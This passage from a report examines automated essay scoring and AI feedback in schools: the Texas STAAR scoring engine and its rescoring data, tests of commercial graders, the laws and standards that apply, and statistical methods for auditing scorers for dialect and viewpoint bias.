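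The timing suggests that pasted text explains at least part of the change, because habits usually form gradually and the online essays grew longer within a few months. Leppänen and colleagues see the jump in length as a strong sign that many students had begun to submit text written at least partly by LLMs, though they say some learners of English may also have absorbed the models' vocabulary. The decline of "delve" in 2025 also suggests pasting. A word that had become part of students' own vocabulary should not vanish within a year, but students hiding their use of AI would delete it, and a newer model might use it less.

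Colando and colleagues also think students' use of LLMs is the most likely explanation, but they don't rule out that students are imitating AI prose they read elsewhere. Very few of the recent reports were fully LLM-like, which would fit students editing what a model gives them, asking it to polish their own drafts, or having picked up some of its style.

Essays written by hand in supervised exams would help, because p would be zero and the whole change would be h. Colando and colleagues report that some statistics instructors have already replaced take-home projects with in-class exams, so more such writing should become available. But students also read LLM prose in search results, in the news and in drafts they have asked a chatbot to write, so even a clear change in exam essays might not come from scores or comments. Attributing a habit to feedback would still require random assignment.

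### Reasons to expect persistence and reasons to doubt it

Repetition is the best reason to expect some effects to persist. A student who writes six essays a year and gets ten comments on each will have read 300 comments after five years. If a tenth of them discourage the first person, the student will have read that advice 30 times. No trial described here lasted nearly that long. Several years of comments might have a lasting effect even if one or two rounds have no measurable effect, so short trials that find no lasting effect are only weak evidence against one that builds slowly.

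Grades would strengthen the effect if the program that comments also scores, or if teachers adopt its standards. A widely used model may also remove the correction that comes from changing teachers. A teacher who dislikes contractions may be followed by one who doesn't care about them, but if every school a student attends uses the same model, she can encounter the same preference every year. Different models' comments overlap, which suggests that changing supplier might not help much.

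However, students reject much of the AI feedback they get. Lu and colleagues cite a study of academic writing in which students who didn't know the source of their comments rejected more than 40 percent of the AI's and fewer than 20 percent of the instructors'. The Zurich students rated the LLM's comments as fairer than the teachers' (8.5 versus 6.7 out of 10), but improved their arguments less after reading the LLM's comments than after reading the teachers'. Liking a comment evidently doesn't guarantee that students will revise much or form a new habit.

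Teachers, classmates and everything a student reads also shape her writing, and most people write differently for different readers. A student who has spoken African American English since childhood is unlikely to lose it because a program corrects her essays, but she could stop using it in anything she writes for school, including a personal narrative where her teacher would have welcomed it. Researchers testing whether the program's influence persists would have to look for that change in her school writing.

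## Systems already used in schools and the rules for checking them

Texas has used a scoring program for its state tests, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), since December 2023. The state had replaced many multiple-choice questions with ones that require written answers, and scoring them all by hand would have been expensive. Texas hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024 (The Texas Tribune, 2024). In *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026), a Texas Education Agency spokesman said that scoring by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year.

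### How the Texas engine works

The engine began with 3,000 answers that people had scored in two rounds. The agency's technical report, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, describes the next steps. Each human rater gives an essay 0 to 3 points for ideas and 0 to 2 for language conventions, and the student receives the sum of two raters' scores. Cambium Assessment, the company behind the engine, copied this arrangement. For each trait it built one model to predict the first rater's score and another to predict the second's, using measures of grammar, spelling, sentence variety, paragraphing and meaning. The engine then works out how likely each total is. For a total of 2, for example,

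P(total = 2) = P₁(0)P₂(2) + P₁(1)P₂(1) + P₁(2)P₂(0)

where P₁ and P₂ are the two models' probabilities for each score. The student gets the most probable total.

Shortly after testing closed, Cambium retrained the models on human scores from that spring, using between 2,515 and 8,144 essays per question. The two raters had agreed on most of these essays. This gives the models more consistent scores to learn from, but they learn less from essays that raters disagreed on, which may include essays in an unusual style or dialect.

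State officials stress that the engine is not generative AI like ChatGPT and does not learn from one answer to the next. It still uses machine learning, as a former education professor points out in Seamon's *Making the Grade* (2026), so it can copy its raters' preferences.

In spring 2024 the engine alone scored about 72 percent of 9.69 million answers. People scored the other 28 percent, and their scores replaced the engine's. About 10 percent of all answers went to people as a random check, 16 percent because the engine's score seemed unlikely to match a human's, and 2 percent because the answer was unusual in some way.

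Fixed rules gave about one essay in ten a zero without a human reading it. Most of these essays had fewer than nine words or were mainly copied from the question or reading passage. The rules also gave a zero to answers written mostly in Spanish, about 0.1 percent of essays. Students can take some of the tests in Spanish, and the agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) states that people score all the responses on those tests.

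### 64,489 requests for a second opinion

A school district or parent who doubts a score can pay for a person to rescore the answer, and the agency waives the fee if the score changes. Requests on the reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. Rescoring raised more than 13,300 scores in 2026, about twice as many as the year before.

The rise in requests doesn't show that the scoring got worse. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, told Menchaca that requests rose because more districts had learned from one another and from the news that they could ask. About 21 percent of requests led to a higher score in 2026, down from about 31 percent in 2025 if corrections exactly doubled between the two years. This drop fits her explanation, since the rate would likely fall if districts sent their most doubtful cases first and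 then widened the search.

The engine had originally scored 58 percent of the answers whose scores rose. That is less than its share of all scoring, if that share was about the same in 2026 as in 2024.

| First scored by | Share of all answers, 2024 | Share of raised scores, 2026 | Raised scores relative to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | 71.8% | 58% | 0.81 |
| People | 28.2% | 42% | 1.49 |

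By this calculation, a human-scored answer was about 1.8 times as likely as a machine-scored one to end up with a higher score. People get the harder answers, so this difference doesn't show that they were the worse scorers. More than half of the answers they scored in 2024 were ones the engine was likely to get wrong. Human raters also found these difficult, and two of them gave an essay the same score on a trait 12 percentage points less often than in the random sample. The reading figures for 2026 may include the Spanish tests, which would increase the human share of all scoring.

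The published figures also don't show what share of the requests concerned machine-scored answers, which the calculation needs. If that share was 58 percent, the two kinds of answer had the same success rate.

Requested rescores aren't a random sample of answers either. *STAAR rescoring issue highlights need to slow down, get testing bill right*, from ATPE, an association of Texas teachers, lists the fee as $50, so a district has good reason to pick answers that look underscored or students who need one more point to reach the next performance level. An answer that scored zero can only stay the same or go up. Dallas's school district submitted more than 5,400 answers, and about 35 percent of the scores rose, but that percentage can't be applied to the answers it didn't submit.

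The agency's reassuring statistic has the same weakness. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026), a reprint of Menchaca's article, reports that scores changed for fewer than 0.5 percent of all written answers on the reading tests. More than 3.2 million students took these tests. If each wrote three answers, as in 2024, the rescoring requests covered only about 0.7 percent of the answers, so only that share of scores would have changed even if every request had succeeded.

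### What a random check shows

The randomly chosen 10 percent of answers that people score give a much better estimate of how often the engine and a human disagree. In spring 2024, the engine's total for ideas, on a scale of 0 to 6, matched the human total on 49 to 59 percent of essays, depending on the question. The two totals differed by two points or more on 7 to 13 percent.

The engine's two models matched human raters' scores about as often as human raters matched each other's. When scoring ideas on a scale of 0 to 3, two people gave an essay the same score in 60 to 69 percent of cases, and each model gave the same score as a person in 60 to 74 percent.

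The 21 percent success rate among rescoring requests in 2026 shows how uncertain a single essay score is, but it is not a sign of a breakdown. The engine's average scores were close to the human averages, so its disagreements must have been split fairly evenly between scores that were too high and scores that were too low. If it differs from the human total for ideas on 46 percent of essays, rescoring a random batch by hand would raise the ideas score of about 23 percent of them. Scores on short answers would rise less often because agreement on them is higher.

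Scott Brister, an appeals judge who ruled in a dispute over Texas school ratings, wrote that a rescore shows whether the engine and a person agreed, but "not necessarily which one was 'right'", according to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. A second reader's higher score is only one more opinion unless several trained readers agree on it.

About eight in ten written answers on the English II test scored zero in December 2023, the first round scored with the engine, compared with about a quarter the previous spring, when people did all the scoring. Texas AFT, a teachers' union, took this as a reason to doubt that the engine scored as people did. The agency replied that many students who take the December test have failed it before. Because both the students and the method of scoring had changed, the two percentages can't show how much the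 engine contributed to the rise in zeros. People could have rescored a random sample of the December answers to find out.

The Gilmer Mirror's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) describes a larger correction in September 2026, when about 27,200 students gained credit for answers of a word or a short phrase. The engine doesn't score these answers, so it wasn't involved. The agency's spokesman gave the example of accepting "ferst" for "first". This was an open judgement about values, in which experts decided that spelling was not part of what a reading question should measure.

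### Group averages and what they leave out

The agency also compared machine and human scores for boys and girls, for Black, Latino and white students, for economically disadvantaged students and for "emergent bilinguals", the Texas term for English learners. The gap between machine and human scores varied very little from group to group. The engine scored ideas 0.02 standard deviations higher than humans did for white students, 0.03 higher for Black and Latino students and 0.04 higher for emergent bilinguals. It scored conventions 0.03 lower for white students and 0.01 lower for Black students. On average, the engine did not noticeably add to any gaps between groups already in the human scores.

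The tables have no row for Asian students, the group whose scores from both e-rater and GPT-4o had differed most from human raters' scores. They also don't cover dialect or the position an essay argues. An engine that had copied its raters' bias against African American English would show no gap between its scores and theirs.

The rescoring figures can't fill this gap because they count 13,300 corrections without recording the reason for each. A score may rise because the engine misread an argument, because it took off too much for a dialect feature, or because the second reader was generous.

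An answer goes to an expert if too large a share of its words are missing from the engine's training sample, a safeguard that probably helps students who write in unusual ways. In spring 2024 the experts gave 97 to 100 percent of these answers a zero, and the technical report raises the possibility of no longer sending them to people. That would save work and barely lower average accuracy. But about 3 percent of the 1,868 third-grade essays flagged for this reason had earned at least a point for ideas. If the flag had meant an automatic zero, about 56 children would have lost a deserved point or more.

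### Commercial graders

Classroom products face much less public scrutiny than state tests. For *Popular AI essay graders often disagree with humans, and each other*, the journalist Todd Feathers independently tested two such products, Grammarly and Writable. He ran 100 essays from the PERSUADE collection, 20 from each of five racial or ethnic groups, through the free versions of both tools.

Expert graders gave two essays the same score, 2 out of 6, but Grammarly and Writable ranked them in opposite order. Grammarly gave the first essay 25 out of 100 and the second 73. Writable gave the first 12.06 out of 18 (67 percent) and the second 6.96 (39 percent). Whether a student's essay scores well could therefore depend on which tool the school bought.

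The tools' average scores rose with the human scores, except that Grammarly's average was lower for essays that humans had scored 3 than for those they had scored 2. Feathers could enter the essay question in Writable but not in Grammarly, which may explain part of the difference. Writable also showed him a warning not to rely entirely on its grades.

Human graders gave English learners average scores 29 percent lower than other students'. The gap was 28 percent with Grammarly and 14 percent with Writable. Writable's gap may be smaller only because its scores cluster towards the middle, and with just 26 essays by English learners, the difference may also be partly due to chance. Feathers didn't alter any essays, so his test can't show which features of an essay raise or lower the tools' scores.

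Companies tend to publish figures on score agreement. CoGrader, which sells a tool for scoring practice essays for the Texas tests, announced in November 2026 that its scores were within one point of the official score for 98.3 percent of 1,764 answers, and identical for 80.4 percent. It said that two trained human raters agree exactly 63 to 75 percent of the time. EdTech Chronicle's *CoGrader's Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point* (2026) reproduces the announcement.

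These numbers are less impressive than they look. For short answers, the tool was within one point 99.7 percent of the time, but Texas scores those answers from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 2, so a program that gave every answer a 1 would always be within one point. The exact-agreement figure is more useful, but the test answers came from scoring guides and training materials for raters. Texas picks its model answers because they clearly illustrate each score, so they are probably easier to score than ordinary student work. CoGrader also calibrates its tool with the state's scoring guides, and the announcement doesn't make clear whether it kept the test answers out of the calibration material. The announcement gives no results by student group, dialect or opinion.

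### How many students use the tools

CoGrader says that more than 100,000 teachers trust it and that it reaches more than a million students in American schools. Such totals may count anyone who ever signed up, so they don't show how many students regularly get AI comments on their writing. Surveys of teachers are more trustworthy but usually cover AI use more broadly. In a survey by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation, 60 percent of American public-school teachers said they had used AI for their work in the 2024–25 school year, but that includes planning lessons and making worksheets. The numbers for automated scoring in state tests are much more reliable, because a state knows how many answers its engine has scored.

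### Asking teachers before switching on a scorer

More than two million students each year take English-proficiency tests from WIDA, an organisation at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Before adopting any automated scoring, WIDA asked educators for their views. Its researchers held focus groups with 16 educators and then surveyed 738 in 32 states, as Rivedal reports in *Educators weigh promise, risks of AI scoring tools for writing*.

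The educators trusted a program to be consistent and liked the idea of quick feedback. They doubted that it would detect the nuances of multilingual students' writing, and they worried about bias against students with disabilities, children who type badly, and writing styles influenced by a home language. They wanted long pilots before any high-stakes use, and a choice between human and automated scoring.

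These answers are useful as a list of things to test, but they are not evidence that a scorer would be biased, because many teachers have little experience of automated scoring. Researchers can easily overlook typing, for example, when they work with essays already in digital form. The reported concerns don't include bias against an opinion, perhaps because tests of English proficiency seldom ask for a political argument.

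### Who has to check

None of the main laws and standards mentions testing essay scoring for dialect or viewpoint bias, though several have provisions that could be read as calling for it.

Texas law requires the state to automatically rescore written answers in its reading tests when one more point would lift a student to the next performance level. The state education agency's *House Bill 8 Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the requirement begins with the new test that replaces STAAR in the 2027–28 school year, but the agency started early, with the December 2025 tests. *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*, an agency bulletin, specifies that people will do the rescoring. The rule helps some students who would otherwise narrowly miss a level, including those whose families would never have asked for a rescore. Students just above the line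 get no automatic rescore, so the rule corrects only scores that were too low. The law deals with individual errors and doesn't require anyone to check whether they follow a pattern.

Hinojosa's Texas bill, *H.B. No. 5282* (2025), would have barred the use of artificial intelligence, including automated scoring engines, for written answers in state tests. LegiPlex's page on *Texas House Bill HB148* (2025) lists the same proposal in a special session that year. Texas was still using its scoring engine in 2026.

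The federal Every Student Succeeds Act requires state tests to be valid, reliable and consistent with recognised professional standards, and states must report results by race, income, disability and English-learner status. The Act also bars these tests from assessing "personal or family beliefs and attitudes", although they may include essay questions that ask for an opinion. A scorer that gave higher marks to essays on one side of a political question would arguably break that rule, but the rule doesn't require states to check for this. It also doesn't cover the tools teachers use in class.

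American civil-rights law bans discrimination by race and national origin in schools that receive federal money, but does not mention dialect. In 1979, a federal court ordered the Ann Arbor, Michigan, school district to help teachers take account of children's African American English when teaching them to read. The ruling concerned teaching rather than test scores, and it came from a single district court.

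The European Union's AI Act lists systems "intended to be used to evaluate learning outcomes" as high-risk, a description that clearly covers essay scoring. A tool that only comments on drafts may not count as high-risk, because the Act exempts some systems that just prepare for a human assessment or improve work a person has already completed.

Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on grounds that include language and political opinion, so a regulator could interpret this duty as covering bias against dialects and viewpoints. But the Act generally lets providers of educational systems assess their own compliance. The duties don't apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed their start from August 2026 to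 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

In England, the exams regulator Ofqual said in 2024 that using AI as the only marker of a student's work would not comply with its rules. It also requires exam boards to monitor their qualifications for features that could disadvantage groups protected by equality law. That law covers race and religion or belief, but not dialect as such or ordinary party-political opinion. A human marker who sees the machine's score first may lean towards it, so using a human marker doesn't remove every bias in the machine's scoring. In Texas, human scorers don't see the machine's score.

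The most relevant professional rules are in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American research and psychology associations last revised in 2014. The *Standards* ask test developers to minimise the influence of linguistic and cultural characteristics that the test isn't meant to measure, to collect evidence on the validity of written-answer scores for relevant groups, and to document the basis for any scoring algorithm. To follow the first rule, a developer would have to check whether dialect affects scores in any exam that isn't meant to measure standard English. Scoring that favoured an irrelevant political view would violate the same rule, though the *Standards* don't mention political preference specifically.

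The associations can't fine a company that ignores the standards, which matter mainly because laws and contracts refer to them. Specialists have since begun to write more detailed guidance for AI. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024), by members of a working group in one of the three associations, discusses algorithmic bias and the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Some of these members work for ETS and Cambium, so they know how scoring engines work, but their employers sell those engines.

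## How to audit a scorer or feedback tool for value neutrality

There is no official procedure for testing a scorer for value neutrality, but testing researchers have worked out most of the steps. The order matters because a gap between two groups means little until the auditor knows how severely the tool scores everyone, and a difference in scores can't be called an error until the auditor has settled what the rubric allows.

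### What the rubric allows to count

Before scoring anything, the auditor lists the features they plan to vary and writes down how each should affect the score, because once the results are in, it's too easy to find a reading of the rubric that excuses them. Suppose a rubric allots up to four points for argument and two for conventions, and lists verb forms under conventions. Changing "she is usually working" to "she be working" may lower the conventions score but should leave the argument score alone. Attacking the Electoral College instead of defending it should change neither score. If the rubric requires only "effective organisation", the auditor has to ask its owners in advance whether an essay that states its thesis last can be effective.

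An auditor should test a scorer with the exact rubric wording that the school will use, because a change in tone can shift the scores. In *The Effect of Rubric Language on Essay Scoring Accuracy in LLMs* (Pol and Xie, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o scored ten American history essays with the official rubric and with two rewordings, one encouraging and one critical in tone. A program checked that the meaning had stayed nearly the same. On a scale of 0 to 6, the scores averaged 0.2 points above the human scores with the encouraging version and 1.2 points below them with the critical version. Ten essays are too few to trust the exact sizes of these differences.

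The same goes for the model version, the settings and even the rounding. Dong, Darr and Lawes (2026), in *NZCER review of NZQA's internal Automated Text Scoring (ATS) Model Performance*, point out that the programming languages Python and R round 2.5 down to 2 but 3.5 up to 4 by default.

None of this tests whether the rubric itself is fair.

### Severity against anchor essays

An auditor can measure a tool's severity by having it score anchor essays, a fixed set of essays with trusted human scores, and subtracting the human average from the tool's average. The difference can be far larger than one would expect from agreement figures.

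*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026) reports an audit of 12 LLMs from four developers. Each model scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's ENEM exam three times on the exam's scale of 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe 189 points below, yet every model's correlation with the human scores fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Models with similar correlations can therefore differ by an average of 219 points, about a fifth of the scale, on the same essays.

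Sunkavalli also used 1,400 English essays that two trained people had scored. The two people's average scores differed by about 1 percent of the scale, while the models' averages spread over 15 to 33 percent of it.

The table gives the Brazilian results for five of the models. "Typical error" is the root-mean-square difference from the human score, which combines severity with disagreement about individual essays:

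typical error² = severity² + remaining error²

The last column uses this equation to work out what would be left after a perfect correction for severity.

| Model | Average difference from human score | Correlation | Typical error | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 183 | 180 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 165 | 163 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | 210 | 159 |
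| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 216 | 158 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 243 | 153 |

Sonnet 4.6 had the largest error of all 12 models before correction and would have the smallest after it. A school that compared only the raw errors would reject it because of an error that subtraction can correct. Developers have since released stronger models, so these numbers are mainly useful as a guide to how much scorers can differ.

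### What calibration repairs

The simplest calibration adds the average difference on the anchor essays back to every score. Sunkavalli tried this on essays that had not served as anchors. The average error across the 12 models fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. A short formula reproduces all three figures:

error ≈ 159 × √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of anchors. The 1/n comes from uncertainty about the tool's true severity, and it's nearly gone by 30 anchors. The 159 is disagreement about individual essays, which more anchors can't remove. Some of it is error in the human scores, which came from websites that correct practice essays. Matching the spread of the human scores as well reduced the error to 154, but that improvement could be chance. A more flexible method that matched the whole distribution did worse, at 178, because 100 essays were too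 few for it.

The remaining error still matters at a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600 points, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56 percent of all the essays, judged against their human scores. Calibration on 100 anchors cut that to 10 percent but raised the share that wrongly passed from 1 to 16 percent, so about a quarter of the essays were still misclassified.

A single correction also works only if the tool is equally severe with weak and strong essays. In the Brazilian data, the models averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 below for the strongest fifth. Part of that pattern comes from chance error in the human scores, so Sunkavalli checked it on the English essays by sorting them by one rater's scores and comparing the models with the other rater. The models compressed the range of scores on two of the four essay sets, did not on a third,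 and widened it on the fourth. An auditor therefore needs anchors at every score level, drawn from the school's own students. The anchors also need to be scored on the school's own rubric, because replacing the five ENEM criteria with a single overall score changed some models' severity by more than half a standard deviation on the same essays.

Some biases take far fewer essays to detect than others. Kucia and colleagues started with five human-scored essays and added five at a time until a 95 percent confidence interval for the average difference between model and human scores excluded zero. Five essays were enough to detect Llama 3.1 70B's harshness on grammar in a collection of essays by English learners. When the model was given a short instruction, detecting its harshness on organisation in another collection took 25 essays in one part and 525 in the other. When it was given the full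 rubric, detecting its very small bias in overall scores on ASAP 2.0 took 515 essays in one part and 1,460 in the other. The researchers detected no bias in two of the 200 combinations of model, trait, prompt and essay collection.

These minimums are too low because the procedure stops at the first interval that excludes zero, and repeated checking will eventually produce one by chance. Intervals based on five essays are also unreliable. A school should treat a result from five essays as a reason to investigate further, and use at least 30 essays to set a correction.

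Severity does not show which students lose points. Neither of Sunkavalli's collections included information about who the writers were, so the audit could not check for gaps between subgroups.

### Gaps between groups

The best-known thresholds come from *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012). Besides the usual minimum of 0.70 for quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), it suggests that human-machine agreement should be less than 0.10 below agreement between two humans. For each group of students, the average machine score should be within 0.10 standard deviations of the average human score, a stricter limit than the 0.15 for all students together.

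These limits are conventions, and other programmes have chosen different ones. PARCC, a test that several American states shared, required a QWK of only 0.40, though it also required exact agreement on 65 percent of essays. A scorer can also pass without scoring essays well. Casabianca and colleagues describe a test question on which machine and human scores had a QWK of 0.86 and almost the same average. The machine scores still reduced the squared error in predicting students' true scores (the averages that many human raters would give) by only 25 percent.

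The group limit can also raise a false alarm. Johnson and McCaffrey explain why in a chapter of *Advancing Natural Language Processing in Educational Assessment*, which Yaneva and von Davier edited (2023). They call a scorer fair in one sense if students with the same true score get the same machine scores on average, whatever their group. A scorer can meet that standard and still pull everyone's scores towards the middle, as good statistical predictions do when they are uncertain. Under some simplifying assumptions, the expected gap for a group is then

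gap = (r² − 1) × the group's distance from the overall average

where r is the correlation between machine scores and true scores. With r² at 0.8, a group that writes half a standard deviation above the average will show a gap of −0.10 and reach the limit, although the scorer treats equally good essays alike. Johnson and McCaffrey recommend estimating the true scores statistically from human ratings, then testing whether group membership still predicts the machine score. Their method assumes that the human ratings are fair, so they want someone to check those first.

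Small groups are a practical problem. If machine and human scores have the same spread and correlate at 0.75, measuring the gap between two groups to within 0.10 standard deviations takes about 380 essays from each. Few schools have that many essays by students with any one first language.

Dong and colleagues reviewed a scorer that New Zealand's qualifications authority built for its national writing test. Using more than 37,000 human-marked essays, they compared machine and human averages for boys and girls, Māori and Pacific students and others, and students facing more or fewer socioeconomic barriers. The two averages differed by less than 0.1 in each group. If that figure is in points on the four-point scale, the differences could be larger than they sound, since 0.1 points was about 0.14 standard deviations of the human marks. Only essays from students near the pass mark had human marks,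 so the review could not test the scorer on the strongest and weakest writers.

The review also looked at the six essays where machine and human marks differed by more than two points. In each case, part of the text had gone missing before the model scored it. Auditors should always read the essays where the marks differ most, because an average over 37,000 essays will never show a fault like that.

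### Matched pairs and how many to use

The auditor then runs a matched-pair test for each dialect or style feature on the list, scoring the unchanged essay twice as a baseline. It also helps to choose essays from the middle of the scale. In the experiment by Jadhav and colleagues, the models gave most maths answers almost full marks whatever their style, which left little variation for a test to detect.

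If the rubric has several criteria, the auditor should check whether a penalty on one also lowers the marks for others. The New Zealand scorer's marks for content, language and structure correlated at 0.81 to 0.83, compared with 0.53 to 0.60 for human markers, so it probably separated the three less well. A dialect feature that legitimately lowers the language mark could then lower the content mark too. Sunkavalli found that scoring each criterion in a separate request roughly halved this kind of overlap in most of the models tested.

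The number of pairs depends on how small a penalty the auditor wants to find. Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 6, and the auditor cares about an average shift of 0.2 points, which is what happens if one student in five loses a point. The score differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.8. For a two-sided test at the 5 percent level with an 80 percent chance of detecting the shift,

n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × 0.8² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 126 pairs

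In the formula, 1.960 sets the rate of false alarms at 5 percent and 0.842 sets the chance of detection at 80 percent. Halving the shift quadruples the number of pairs needed. Kucia and colleagues needed so many essays to detect the bias on ASAP 2.0 because it was small. The average difference was 0.05 points, and the published figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.86, so the formula gives about 2,300 essays for an 80 percent chance of detection.

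### Why "no significant difference" doesn't prove neutrality

Suppose the auditor uses only 30 pairs and finds that the dialect version scores 0.2 points lower on average. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 0.1, so the difference is not statistically significant. A vendor could report that the test found no bias, but the result is also consistent with a penalty of half a point. The test would miss a real penalty of 0.2 points about three times in four, and a vendor that collected fewer pairs would be even more likely to pass.

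An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the scorer. The auditor first sets a margin, such as 0.2 points, and then has to show that the shift is smaller than that in both directions. In practice, the whole 90 percent confidence interval has to lie between −0.2 and +0.2. If the true shift is zero, an 80 percent chance of passing takes

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.8² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 138 pairs

The first number is smaller than before because each direction gets its own one-sided test at 5 percent. The second is larger because the scorer has to pass both tests, so each test may fail only 10 percent of the time. To pass with 138 pairs, the observed average has to be within about 0.09 points of zero. If the scorer has a real but tolerable shift of 0.1, showing that it's below 0.2 takes about 396 pairs.

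Very large samples cause the opposite confusion because, as Meng and colleagues note, even tiny differences come out as significant with 5,875 essays. With that many essays and the standard deviation in the example, an auditor would usually detect a shift of 0.03 points, which hardly any student would notice. The auditor should report the size of the shift and its interval, and compare both with the margin.

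Testing many features requires more pairs per feature. If a neutral scorer has an 80 percent chance of passing each of ten separate equivalence tests, it has only about an 11 percent chance of passing all ten. With about 250 pairs per feature, its chance of passing all ten rises to around 80 percent.

An audit that finds no difference covers only the features that someone thought to vary. Its result is also an average, in which large gains and losses can cancel out, so the auditor should check how widely the individual differences are spread.

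### Opposed essays of equal quality

To test for viewpoint bias, the auditor needs equally good essays on opposite sides of an issue. The auditor can start by having one skilled writer produce both from a single plan, with the same number of claims, kinds of evidence, length and number of deliberate mistakes, and with the counterargument in the same place. When Radharapu and colleagues had LLMs write short answers for opposite sides, they used another copy of the model as a critic to make sure that neither answer conceded the point. A student essay may concede something, but both essays in a pair should concede about the same amount.

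A shared plan doesn't make the arguments equally good, since one side may simply have better evidence. People therefore have to judge the essays without seeing the machine's scores. Comparing two essays is usually easier than giving each a number, and the Bradley–Terry model turns many such comparisons into a quality value q for each essay:

probability that judges prefer essay A to essay B = q_A ÷ (q_A + q_B)

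Two essays with equal values should each win about half the time. Such judgments are noisy, so each pair needs several judges. Christodoulou and Wheadon, who run a company that sells assessment by comparison, report in *The black box of AI assessment* that two people agree about 85 percent of the time on which of two pieces of creative writing is better. Agreement may well be lower for political essays.

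The judges can also introduce the bias that the test is meant to find. Suppose half of them lean left and favour left-wing essays by 0.6 points, and half lean right and favour right-wing essays by 0.2. The panel's average will then put a left-wing essay 0.2 points ahead of an equally good right-wing one. If the auditor keeps only the pairs that the panel rates as equal, the left-wing essays will actually be 0.2 points worse, and a neutral scorer will seem biased against the left. Having equal numbers of judges from each side solves this only if both sides are equally biased.

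The auditor in this example can see that the two camps are 0.8 points apart, but not how much each camp contributes to the gap. It's safer to match the essays twice, once using each camp's judgments. If the scorer gives left-wing essays higher scores even in pairs that the left-leaning judges consider equal, judges' loyalty to their own side can't explain the result. If the result depends on whose judgments the auditor uses, the test is inconclusive.

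An LLM can also match the essays in place of people, and *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) tests how well rankings built from LLM comparisons reproduce human ones. LLMs are more consistent than people. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), two models agreed 92 percent of the time on whether a pair of answers was even-handed, while agreement in a similar evaluation with human graders was 85 percent. But two models with the same political lean would also agree. If the model that matches the essays shares the scorer's bias, it will treat a weak essay for the favoured side as equal to a strong one against it, and the scorer will look neutral when it gives both the same score.

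The number of questions matters at least as much as the number of essays. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which tests how LLMs answer questions about international conflicts, treats pairs built from the same template as related rather than independent when it calculates its margins of error. The same applies to essays on one question. If an auditor has 126 pairs, 21 on each of six questions, and results within a question correlate at only 0.1, then

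effective number of pairs = 126 ÷ (1 + 20 × 0.1) = 42

The writers' time would be better spent producing fewer pairs of essays per question and covering more questions. Some questions should be nonpolitical, such as whether school should start later, to show how much the scores of supposedly equal essays differ even when politics isn't involved.

Before the test, the auditor should also ask the model for its own view on each question, so that the test can show whether essays that match that view score higher. An average across all questions can hide this bias if the scorer favours the left on some and the right on others. The test still covers only the opinions in the sample. A scorer that treats mainstream positions on taxation equally may not do the same for a religious argument or a position that few people hold.

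### Comments on the same draft

For a feedback tool, the auditor submits each draft several times: with different identity labels, with only a name, and twice with neither. Differences between the two unlabelled submissions show how much the comments vary by chance. Readers who can't see the labels then count the comments on each draft by type, such as evidence, organisation, grammar and praise. Unlike word lists, these counts show whether students with some labels get less advice about their arguments. To also look for marked words, which are unusually common in the feedback for one group, the auditor should choose the words using half the drafts and measure them in the other half, so that the chance differences that led to a word being chosen aren't also counted as evidence.

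The pairs from the earlier steps can also be used to test for viewpoint bias in a tool that gives feedback but no scores. If the tool advises adding a counterargument in 60 percent of 200 essays on one side of a question and 45 percent of 200 equally good essays on the other, the difference is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10, and the tool would fail the test.

Tests that use identity labels miss what the model infers about the student from the essay itself, such as the language background that GPT-4o sometimes recognised in the study by Yang and colleagues. Dialect pairs catch some of this. Counting comments doesn't show whether a difference in feedback is good teaching, so the auditor needs the list of permitted features from the start. It also doesn't show what students do with the advice.

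### Repeating the audit when the model changes

Sunkavalli's audit included five comparisons between an older and a newer model, four of them within the same family. In all five, the two models differed in severity by more than chance would explain.

| Change | Shift in average score (scale of 1,000) | Change in QWK, 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
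| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

Newer versions were sometimes more lenient and sometimes more severe, even within one model family, so a school can't predict which way scores will shift. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years, its students' scores would have fallen by about three-quarters of a standard deviation with no change in their writing. Recalibrating on 100 anchors would remove nearly all of that drop.

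The Llama row is a real example of an inconclusive result. The interval for the change in QWK includes zero, so there was no significant change in agreement. It also extends beyond Sunkavalli's equivalence margin of 0.02, so the test did not show that agreement stayed the same. Meanwhile, the average score fell by 71 points.

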